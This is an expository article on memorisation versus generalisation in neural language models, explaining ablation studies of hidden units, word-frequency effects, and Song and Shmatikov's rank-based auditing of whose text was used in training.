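# Memorisation of rare sequences and generalisation on frequent words in neural language models: the evidence from ablating hidden units

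## Word frequency, memorisation and ablation

A neural language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. During training, a procedure runs through a large body of text and adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The trained model can predict a word correctly either because it has learned a pattern that also holds in new text or because it has stored the particular passage in which the word occurred. The difference matters in practice, since a model that stores passages can reproduce them, including private or copyrighted ones.

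Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, proposed that text-generation models learn general patterns for the most frequent words but memorise the sequences in which less frequent words occur. Their main test of this was to switch off parts of the network and measure how much accuracy fell. Is the proposal true, and can this test show that it is?

### Predicting the next word

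Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use "so long and thanks for" as an example context. Their illustrative model assigns the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model spreads its probability over every word in its vocabulary.

Between the context and the probabilities lies the network. It turns each word into a list of numbers and combines these numbers using weights, which are the values that training adjusts. The result is an internal state, itself a list of numbers. Each number in it is a hidden unit, or neuron, and the value a unit takes for a given input is its activation. To score a candidate word, the network multiplies each activation by a weight specific to that word and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores $u$ into probabilities:

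$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This makes every probability positive and ensures that the probabilities sum to one. Adding one to a word's score multiplies its odds against any other word by about 2.7.

Training also needs a measure of error. The usual one is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is about 2.53, and a model that was certain of the right word would have a loss of zero. Over a passage $x^1, \dots, x^l$ the losses add up:

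$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{l} \log \Pr(x^j \mid x^1, \dots, x^{j-1})$$

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce this sum. The formula doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities, so a stored passage and a learned rule reduce the loss equally if they put the same probability on the right word.

(Strictly speaking, current models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of 12 words that splits into 27 tokens. A rare word may therefore reach the model as a string of fairly common pieces, and some studies count the frequency of tokens instead of words.)

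The evidence comes from two types of network. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a single hidden state after each word. In the simplest version, the new state depends on the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and on the numbers $e_t$ for the current word. Jurafsky and Martin write this as $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + We_t)$, where $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an added memory cell. Aalto University describes three learned gates that control the flow of information, one of which determines what the cell discards. Song and Shmatikov's model of Reddit comments was a one-layer LSTM.

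The transformer, the most widely used type today, keeps a separate state for each position in the text and passes these states through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, weighting each by its relevance and adding up the results. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a table of weights, applies a non-linear function to the results (the standard example sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second table. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's hidden units. The original transformer had 2,048 of them in each MLP layer, for a state of 512 numbers. In studies of transformers, "neurons" usually means these units.

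### The long tail of word frequencies

A handful of words make up a large part of any text, and most of the vocabulary rarely appears. Zipf's law describes this pattern by setting a word's frequency equal to a constant $C$ divided by its frequency rank (Lestrade, 2017, *Unzipping Zipf's law*).

The Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, contains "the" 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. With $C$ set at 70,000, the formula gives 35,000 for the second word and about 23,300 for the third, so it fits roughly. It also predicts 70 occurrences for the word at rank 1,000 and seven for the word at rank 10,000. In one pass through such a text, a model would train on about 70,000 examples of "the" but only about seven of the word at rank 10,000.

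Piantadosi (2014) stresses in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* that Zipf's law is only approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts and found that one version fitted more than 40% of them. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the frequencies of very rare words fall more steeply than the simple formula implies. The exact curve matters little here. In a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the formula assigns about 82% of all occurrences to the 1,000 most common. Song and Shmatikov measured 86.9% for the most common fifth of the vocabulary in their Reddit training data. A model's average accuracy therefore depends mostly on its accuracy on frequent words, and it could handle rare words badly, or by a different method, with little effect on the average.

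### What "rare" can mean

Word frequency is the number of times a single word occurs in the training text. A whole passage has a count of its own, sequence duplication, which is the number of copies of that passage in the training text. A combination of words can also be unusual, in the sense that the general patterns of the language make it improbable, even when every word in it is common. Discussions of memorisation often use "rare" for all three, although they come apart easily:

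| Text | Its words | Likely copies | Predictable from general patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence: "to any person obtaining a copy of this software" | Common | Very many | Partly |
| Lewis Carroll: "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" | Rare | Many | Hardly |
| An email about getting home late for dinner | Common | One | Mostly |
| "My sister keeps the cold door under her left book" | Common | One | Hardly |
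| A private person's name and street address | Rare | One | Only the format |

The counts are not wholly independent, because a passage cannot have more copies than its rarest word has occurrences. Each new copy of Carroll's poem therefore also makes "slithy" a little less rare. But common words barely limit how few copies a passage can have, so the dinner email and the licence can consist of equally ordinary words.

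The licence and the address are the most useful pair of examples. If memorisation follows the rarity of words, a model should store the address but would not have to store the licence. If it follows the number of copies, the reverse should be true. Web data contains both kinds of text. Jurafsky and Martin write that developers' standard filters include removing duplicate documents and boilerplate, and that attempts to filter out phone numbers and email addresses do not always succeed.

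### Generalisation and verbatim memorisation

A model generalises when it predicts well on text that was not in its training data. It has memorised a training passage verbatim if, given the beginning, it continues the passage word for word. A model can do both, because the two are observed on different texts.

A single correct prediction can come from either memorisation or generalisation. Jurafsky and Martin use the question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" to explain how word prediction can answer questions. A good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". It may have memorised this question with its answer, or it may have learned from other questions about authors that a name comes next, and learned the right name from the many books and web pages about Darwin. If the model gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.9, the log loss is about 0.11 in either case.

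Testing a model on more cases can show that it has generalised, but not whether it has memorised a particular answer. Suppose a model completes "The square root of 4 is" with "2", and also gives 85 as the square root of 7,225, a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. It has generalised about square roots, but it may still have stored the easy answer, which appears in many schoolbooks, and worked out only the hard one. A more direct test is to train models with and without a given passage and measure how much better the models trained on it predict it. This difference is called counterfactual memorisation.

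Even a word-for-word continuation is imperfect evidence that a model has stored a text. A model given "one, two, three, four" will continue with "five, six, seven" whether or not it has stored any particular text containing that sequence. The evidence is much stronger for a long passage that the model could not produce from general patterns, such as one that includes a stranger's house number.

### Ablation

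Ablation intervenes inside the network, whereas all of these tests look at its outputs. The experimenter fixes the activations of one or more hidden units at the same value for every input, runs the model again on the same text, and measures the change in accuracy or loss. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used this procedure to compare image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, and Song and Shmatikov later applied it to text.

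A toy network has three hidden units, A, B and C, with activations 2, 1 and 3. Its vocabulary has two words, "road" and the much rarer "Thornaby". The score for "road" is A + B, and the score for "Thornaby" is B + C. The correct next word is "Thornaby".

| Change to the network | Score, "road" | Score, "Thornaby" | Probability of "Thornaby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| A fixed at zero | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
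| B fixed at zero | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| C fixed at zero | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| C fixed at its average over many texts, say 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Only the weight from B to "road" set to zero | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |

The prediction depends heavily on C. Ablating A improves it, because A favoured the wrong word. Ablating B makes no difference, even though B was active, because B raised both scores equally. So a unit that seems unimportant for one prediction may still affect the scores, and might matter a good deal for another prediction.

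The constant is commonly zero or the unit's average activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but some units are rarely near zero. Fixing a unit at its average keeps it at a more typical level and removes only its variation between inputs. Morcos and colleagues nevertheless found that using the average did more damage than using zero in their image classifiers, and they settled on zero.

In language models, the choice between setting units to zero and setting them to their average seems to matter less. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated random halves of the units in the attention layers of several models. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with averages and to 48.0% with zeros. Most of these units have activations centred on zero, so the two methods set them to similar values. Units in MLP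 layers behave differently, and the experiment did not cover them. Setting each unit to its most frequent value left accuracy slightly higher, at 51.3%. Resampling, which replaces activations with those from an unrelated input, reduced it to between 18% and 27%.

Pochinkov and colleagues explain such differences by supposing that ablation does two kinds of harm. It removes the information a unit was carrying, and it can also push the rest of the network into states outside its normal range, which acts as noise. If they are right, a fall in accuracy does not measure only what the ablated units contributed.

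Experimenters also differ in how they choose the units. In random ablation, they switch off a growing share, perhaps 10%, then 20%, and so on, regardless of what the units do. They often repeat this with several random selections to reduce the effect of chance, and plot accuracy against the share of units removed. In targeted ablation, they first identify units or weights linked to a given text or behaviour, then remove them and compare the damage to that text with the damage to others. In the toy network, ablating C because it feeds only "Thornaby" is targeted. Ablating one unit at random lowers the probability of "Thornaby" from 0.73 to 0.60 on average, but this average combines one large loss, one gain and one case of no change.

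The last row of the table shows an operation on a weight instead of an activation. A weight is a single connection, so setting it to zero can change one of a unit's effects and leave the others in place. Removing B's connection to "road" changes the prediction, although removing B entirely does not. In the MLP layer of the original transformer, each hidden unit has 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as fixing the unit's activation at zero. Setting all the incoming weights to zero may not, because the unit's bias, a constant added to its input, can keep it active. Editing a weight also changes the stored model until someone reverses the edit, whereas ablating an activation lasts only while the experimenter applies it.

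## Ablation tests of memorisation in image classifiers

Song and Shmatikov took their ablation test from work on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An experimenter can force a classifier to memorise by shuffling the labels of its training images, so that a picture of a frog may be labelled "truck". No general pattern then connects pictures with labels, so a network that still gets the labels right must have stored them. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues used shuffled labels to test whether losing hidden units does more damage to networks that memorise.

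### Why a memorising network should be easier to damage

Morcos and colleagues base their argument on how long a description of the training labels has to be. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. If the labels are true, rules for distinguishing the classes, such as frogs and trucks, cover nearly all of them. If the labels are random, a description has to list every label, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per image and roughly 166,000 bits in total. They reason that a network with the longer description must use more of its capacity, and so more of its units. A randomly chosen unit is then more likely to be one the stored labels depend on, so removing it is more likely to cause errors.

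They offer this only as a rough intuition, and they assume that the memorising network uses a non-negligible part of its capacity. In a huge network with only a handful of stored labels, random ablation would mostly remove unused units. The argument also leaves open how many times the network stores each label. Extra copies would take up capacity but make the network less sensitive to ablation.

### The cumulative ablation curve

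Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: an MLP with two hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map, or channel, showing where its pattern occurs. In the two convolutional networks, a "unit" is a whole channel.

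"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) compares versions of an MLP and of convolutional networks trained with different shares of the labels shuffled. It sets units to zero in random order, a growing share at a time, and measures accuracy at each step. The ablation covers all hidden units in the MLP but only the last three layers of the convolutional networks, and is repeated with ten random orders. Accuracy is measured on the training images, because nobody can predict a random label for a new image. All the accuracy curves therefore start near 100% and end at chance, but they fall at different rates.

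The area under such a curve condenses it into one number. Here are two invented networks with ten classes:

| Share of units ablated | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.68 |
| Fragile network | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 0.40 |

When units were deleted one at a time, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. This held on all three datasets, although networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy faster than those with fewer. Morcos and colleagues found the same difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they added random noise to every unit, so the effect isn't specific to deleting units one at a time.

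Shuffled labels are an extreme case, since a network can fit them only by memorising. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, varying only the random starting weights, data order and learning rate (the size of the training steps). The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, a larger area under the ablation curve went with a smaller generalisation error, though the networks formed distinct clusters rather than a smooth line.

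Morcos and colleagues ran two further experiments to see whether the area under the ablation curve could replace a test on unseen images. Over the course of training, the area had a rank correlation of −0.728 with test loss. Across 192 CIFAR-10 models, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, its rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.914. When they drew random subsets of 48 settings and picked the one with the largest area, they got one of the five best settings 83% of the time and the best 13% of the time.

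Both correlations are strong, but neither shows that memorisation makes a network less robust to ablation. The correlation with test loss was measured in one network during training, when robustness and test loss might have changed for separate reasons. The correlation with test accuracy was measured across networks with different settings, and a setting such as the learning rate might affect generalisation and robustness separately. The shuffled-label experiment is better evidence of cause, because the experimenters changed how much the network had to memorise.

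In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) proposed using robustness to judge whether a network relies on unwanted memorisation. The experiments show that memorising networks tend to be fragile, but this test would work only if fragile networks memorise and robust ones do not.

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, provides a counterexample. Morcos and colleagues trained MLPs on MNIST with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or entirely shuffled labels. Both kinds of network lost very little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, the shuffled-label networks lost accuracy much faster. The proposed explanation is that training with dropout produces only enough copies of the stored information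 to withstand the dropout fraction used in training. A network that had memorised every label could therefore pass a mild ablation test. Song and Shmatikov trained the models for their ablation test without dropout.

### Selective units and damage to single classes

The same experiments raised a question about what individual units contribute. Some units respond mainly to one class, and researchers had often singled these out as the interpretable parts of a network. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index:

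$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating the unit was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

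Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy averaged over all classes is a poor measure of a unit's importance. One of their networks, AlexNet, classified photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall drop equals a net loss of about 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and these two classes lost 38 between them. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

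For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The worst of 365 results could look bad by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of units, and found that this did less damage to single classes than removing real units. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its overall importance, but found that it did predict how much accuracy the worst-hit class would lose.

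They also compared targeted with random ablation. Removing the five most damaging units for a class, chosen one after another, lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made a negligible difference. This is unsurprising, because ten units picked at random from the layer's 256 would include on average fewer than one of the ten most damaging. A small random ablation can therefore easily miss a strong dependence on a few units.

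Later work has mostly upheld both findings. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating the class-selective units of a trained ResNet-50 harmed overall accuracy less than ablating random ones. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off class-specific units in an audio classifier changed performance on particular classes, while random ablation had smaller, scattered effects.

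Redundancy makes all these results harder to interpret. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found the same weak or negative relation between selectivity and importance when they ranked units across a whole network. When they ranked units within each layer, the relation became positive in networks with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. The relation reversed because deeper layers contain more selective units and also more redundant ones. In one 500-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full performance.

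The damage from an ablation depends on what the ablated units do and on how many other units can substitute for them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that ablation can only test a unit's role in a network already trained with that unit, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. When they instead trained networks to have less selective units, they could cut average selectivity on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2.5 without losing test accuracy.

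### From memorising networks to memorised images

An ablation curve describes a whole network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) instead looked for the fewest units they had to remove to make the network misclassify an individual image.

Researchers gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, until it fitted nearly all the training images. They then tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. For each image, they searched for the unit whose removal would most increase the loss on that image while keeping the average loss on other training images low. The search used gradients, which estimate how a small change in each unit would affect the loss. They set the unit to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. To avoid counting predictions that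 changed only because of a tiny disturbance, they averaged the network's output over five noisy versions of the image.

Mislabelled images required the removal of 5.1 units on average, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. More than 90% of the mislabelled images required fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The critical units were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both groups.

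This need not conflict with Morcos and colleagues' argument that memorisation takes up more of the network, because each stored label may depend on few units while 5,000 stored labels together depend on many. At about five units per image, 5,000 images would need some 25,000 units if none were shared. A network of this size has far fewer channels, so the images must share units.

The count might also be low simply because the prediction for a mislabelled image is easy to flip. A frog labelled "truck" still looks like a frog, so the features that the network learned from thousands of other frogs raise the score for "frog". Removing a few units may be enough to change the prediction. For a correctly labelled frog, those features support the label, so the search has to remove many more units. The count measures how easily a prediction flips, which is related to, but not the same as, how compactly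 the network stores it.

Maini and colleagues then tried to confine memorisation to units chosen in advance. In their method, example-tied dropout, a fixed fraction of the units in each layer stays active throughout training. Each training image is also assigned a small set of the remaining units, which is active only when that image comes up. The permanently active units can learn patterns common to many images, while each image's own set can learn what is peculiar to that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific units.

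| Accuracy before → after switching off the image-specific units | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Unseen test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

After ablation, the network reproduced only 3.1% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on unseen images rose slightly. Guessing would have reproduced 10% of the wrong labels, which suggests that the network now often names the true class of mislabelled images. Many of the correctly labelled images that it no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual, or had been mislabelled in the original dataset. An ordinary dropout network and a sparse network, each with a comparable share of active units, still fitted over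 99% of the wrong labels.

The separation is good but imperfect. In one series of settings, raising the share of permanently active units from 10% to 60% lifted accuracy on correctly labelled images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the network also reproduced more of the wrong labels, 6.9% instead of 2.8%. More importantly, although example-tied dropout shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen units, it is no evidence that ordinary training does so.

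### Unusual images instead of wrong labels

A correctly labelled but atypical image is a better analogue for a rare word than a mislabelled image is, because a rare word in a sentence is usually the right word. An atypical image is so unlike the others in its class that a network tends to misclassify it unless it was trained on that image. Maini and colleagues also examined such images, without adding any wrong labels.

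Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained only that layer, on typical images alone. If the network could still classify the atypical images, the layer had not been necessary for memorising them. The network could still classify them whichever layer was reset, whereas a few layers had seemed to matter for mislabelled images. Maini and colleagues conclude that the network spreads its memory of atypical images more widely. Some of the recovery may instead be generalisation, since general patterns may help a little with an atypical image but cannot help with a random label. They did not report a count of critical units for atypical images, so the figure of 5.1 applies only to mislabelled ones.

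*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports ablation tests on atypical images of land birds over water and water birds over land. Zeroing up to three channels of a ResNet-50 shifted training accuracy on these groups by as much as 11.96 points, compared with at most 2.15 for birds on their usual background. This supports the idea that unusual cases can depend on few units. But before ablation the network classified only 47.8% and 69.6% of the two unusual groups correctly, so it had not memorised them as the networks trained on shuffled labels had memorised their images.

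Memorisation also depends on the type of training. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied image networks that learn without labels. Many units throughout these networks were highly sensitive to individual training images, especially atypical ones. In classifiers trained with labels, units responded more to whole classes. Language models resemble both, since they train on unlabelled text but choose each word from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses a class.

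### From images to text

The procedure transfers easily to language models. Zhou and colleagues' warning about averages applies even more to text, because a few common words make up most of what the model predicts. Song and Shmatikov did report accuracy separately for frequent and less frequent words.

The comparison that Morcos and colleagues used to interpret the ablation curve does not transfer as easily to language models. They compared networks they had forced to memorise with networks they had not. Song and Shmatikov compared two groups of words within one model, without controlling which words it memorised. A steeper fall for rare words is consistent with memorisation, but the image experiments cannot rule out other causes.

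Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested more directly whether the findings on images apply to text. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels in 12 text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. In four transformers with 12 layers each, replacing or retraining any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in most detail, undoing all of it required changing seven to ten layers. So memorisation is not confined to a single layer in text classifiers either. However, Dankers and Titov caution that a network may memorise a wrong label differently from a long string of words.

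*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that difference in small language models trained on children's stories. Some models saw 100 ordinary stories 128 times each, while others saw 100 stories with random strings of tokens attached, equally often. A search for the units responsible for memorisation worked well on the random strings, which Ghosal and colleagues liken to wrong labels. It worked less well on the ordinary stories, and removing the units it found there did more harm to the model's predictions on other text. General patterns help a model predict an ordinary passage but not a random string or a shuffled label, so the units that help it reproduce the passage may also help it predict other text.

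## Rare and frequent words in recurrent text models: the 2019 study

Song and Shmatikov began studying memorisation because of a practical problem. The European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people rights over how companies process their data, but people have no easy way to find out whether their comments or messages were used to train a text model. Song and Shmatikov wanted a test, which they call auditing, that such a person could run from outside using only the words the model outputs. It worked much better than expected from the models' ordinary accuracy figures, and they explain this with the hypothesis about rare and frequent words.

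### Three small models

They trained each of three models on text by 300 randomly chosen people. The first is the one-layer LSTM that predicts the next word of a Reddit comment. The second translates TED talks, and the third replies to lines of film dialogue. The last two are sequence-to-sequence models, each made of two LSTMs. The encoder reads the source sentence and passes its final state to the decoder, which produces the output one word at a time. The translation model also has an attention module, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's states for individual source words.

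Every LSTM had 128 hidden units and was trained for 30 passes through the text, with 50% dropout to limit overfitting (fitting the training text at the expense of new text). The usual check showed little overfitting, since accuracy on unseen text was close to accuracy on training text. But the models were not very accurate. A version of the Reddit model trained on text from 100 people predicted 20% of words correctly.

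The vocabulary was the 5,000 most frequent words of the training text, and a marker for "unknown" replaced all others. "Rare" can therefore only mean less frequent within this list, and many of the words in its lower part are everyday words. The model never received surnames or street names that fell outside the list, so it could not have memorised them.

### The gap in log probability

Their first piece of evidence is a set of histograms of the log probability that each model gave to the correct word. They drew separate histograms for training and unseen text, and for the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary (1,000 words) and the remaining 4,000 words.

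In all three models, the histograms for training and unseen text almost coincide for the 1,000 frequent words. The models did worse on the 4,000 less frequent words in both kinds of text, and clearly worse in unseen text than in training text.

A gap like this barely affects the average loss, because the less frequent words make up so little of the text. Song and Shmatikov show the gap only as a graph, so assume for illustration that it is 0.5 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.) With that gap, a typical less frequent word would get about 1.65 times as much probability in training text as in unseen text. On Reddit these words make up 13.1% of the training text, and the frequent words, with no gap, make up 86.9%. The average gap is then

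$$0.869 \times 0 + 0.131 \times 0.5 \approx 0.07 \text{ nats}$$

Researchers often report loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Increasing the loss by 0.07 nats would raise a perplexity of 100 to only about 107.

| Data | Frequent words' share of training text | Frequent words' share of unseen text | Average gap, if the gap on the rest is 0.5 nats |
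|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 86.9% | 88.1% | 0.07 |
| TED talks | 89.5% | 90.4% | 0.05 |
| Film dialogue | 93.1% | 94.1% | 0.03 |

The table also shows that unseen text contained slightly more frequent words, which can hide the gap further. Suppose the Reddit model's loss is 3 nats per frequent word in both kinds of text, and 7 nats per less frequent word in training text but 7.5 in unseen text (these figures are invented too). The average loss is then 3.524 on training text and 3.536 on unseen text, a gap of about 0.01 nats, even though the gap is 0.5 nats on the less frequent words, which make up four-fifths of the vocabulary.

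The 300 people were a random sample, so their text should be about as hard to predict as other people's. The gap is therefore good evidence that the models' predictions of less frequent words depend on which texts were in the training data. It is weaker evidence that the models stored whole sequences, because a model could predict a person's comments better without storing any of them. If one person wrote constantly about the same video game, for example, the model could learn which words go together in discussions of that game.

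### The gap in predicted rank

Deployed services rarely release probabilities, so Song and Shmatikov assumed that an auditor sees only a ranking of candidate words from most to least likely. For each word, they compared its frequency rank with the rank the model gave it when it was the correct answer. All three models ranked the correct word higher in training text than in unseen text, and the difference was much larger for less frequent words.

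They found that memorisation left a much stronger signal in ranks than in probabilities. A rough calculation suggests why. If the model's probabilities follow Zipf's law, the word at rank 3,000 has a thousandth of the probability of the word at rank 3. Multiplying a word's probability by 1.65 then moves it from rank 3,000 to about rank 1,820, but from rank 3 only to about rank 2. Probabilities are closer together low in the ranking, so a small increase there moves a word up many places.

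Accuracy counts only whether the top-ranked word is correct, and these models typically put one of the 1,000 frequent words at the top. A less frequent word can rise by a thousand places because its sentence was in the training text and still be far from the top, so accuracy doesn't change.

### Auditing with rare words

The auditing procedure uses this difference in ranks to decide whether a person's text was in the training data. The auditor first collects text by other people, splits those people into two groups, and trains a "shadow model" on one group's text. Since the auditor knows whose text was used, the shadow model provides examples of how a model ranks words written by members and by non-members of the training set. The auditor summarises each person's ranks in a histogram and trains a simple classifier to distinguish members' histograms from non-members'. Finally, the auditor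 runs the text of the person being checked through the target model and classifies the resulting histogram.

Song and Shmatikov used ten shadow models for each task and tested the procedure on 300 members and 300 non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. With the full ranking and no limit on queries, the classifier made no mistakes on any of the three models. When the shadow models differed from the target in type and size, it was still right at least 96.5% of the time.

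With few queries, the choice of text mattered a great deal. In one version of the test, the auditor submitted randomly chosen texts by the person. In the other, the auditor added up the frequencies of the words to be predicted in each text and submitted the texts with the lowest totals. Random texts gave poor results with fewer than eight queries. Of the texts with rare words, a single one was enough for an accurate decision on the Reddit and film-dialogue models. (A total also grows with length, so this rule favours short texts. But short texts give the auditor fewer words to go on, so their shortness probably doesn't explain the advantage.)

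Another experiment restricted how much of the ranking the auditor could see. It shows where in the ranking the signal lies:

| Words of the ranking visible to the auditor | Reddit | TED translation | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 72.3% | 57.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 92.8% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 94.8% | 64.7% |
| 500 | 97.0% | 97.2% | 93.5% |

*Share of people whom the audit classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.*

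On Reddit and film dialogue, the audit is little better than guessing until the auditor can see well below the top 50 words. This fits the rank evidence, since most of the difference between training and unseen text lies far down the list. With the translation model, the auditor could tell whose text had been used in training even when shown only the top word. In a 2018 version of the paper, *The Natural Auditor*, Song and Shmatikov concluded that translation models are more prone than word-prediction models to memorise training sequences. The task may also contribute, because a source sentence narrows down the possible translations. The correct word is therefore likely to rank near the top whether or not the model has seen the sentence, and small differences between training and unseen text become visible there.

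### Round-trip translation

Song and Shmatikov tested whether the audit would still work on text that kept a person's subjects and style but lost the exact wording. They machine-translated Reddit comments from English to Japanese and back, using Google's service and then Yandex's. The results were often barely comprehensible. Yandex turned one comment about adults treating themselves to "a big fat sugar snack" into a remark about "your big fat candy" and the handling of grief.

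The audit was right for everyone on the original comments, but for only 58% of people after Google's translation and 50% after Yandex's. It recognised 51 of the 300 members after Google's translation and 3 after Yandex's. The exact wording clearly matters, because the drop should have been smaller if the model had learned only general features of how each person writes.

But members still tended to score higher than non-members. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.86 after Google's translation and 0.78 after Yandex's. The classifier labelled nearly everyone a non-member because their scores fell below a threshold it had learned from undistorted text. The remaining difference in scores could come from short phrases that survived the translation or from each person's favourite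 words and subjects. In the second case, the model would have learned something about a person that is not a stored sequence.

### The ablation experiment

The evidence so far comes from the models' outputs. Song and Shmatikov also looked for support for their hypothesis inside the network, using random ablation as Morcos and colleagues had done with image classifiers. Those classifiers lost training accuracy faster as more units were ablated if they had memorised their labels.

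They retrained the Reddit and translation models without dropout and kept the other settings. They then set a random fraction of the hidden values to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word in its training text. The fraction ranged from 10% to 50% on Reddit and from 10% to 90% on translation. In a state of 128 units, 10% is about 13 units. They recorded accuracy separately for the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary (500 words) and for the remaining 4,500 words. The histograms used a cutoff of 20% instead.

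Before any ablation, accuracy was similar for the two groups of words. In both models, accuracy fell more on the less frequent words as the share of ablated units grew. Song and Shmatikov plot these results as curves but do not quantify the difference or report how many random selections of units they tried.

Because accuracy on less frequent words fell faster, the researchers conclude that predicting these words depends more on specific hidden units. This is an interpretation of the curves. They then conclude that predicting these words "involves more memorization", an inference that relies on the comparison with image classifiers.

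Before ablation, accuracy was similar for frequent and less frequent words. Less frequent words are normally harder to predict, and in the histograms the models gave them lower probabilities even in training text, so a model with similar accuracy on both groups has probably fitted its training text very closely. Removing dropout would encourage this, so the ablated models may well have memorised more than the audited ones. The ablation therefore tests the hypothesis on models that differ from those the hypothesis was meant to explain. It also includes no curve for unseen text.

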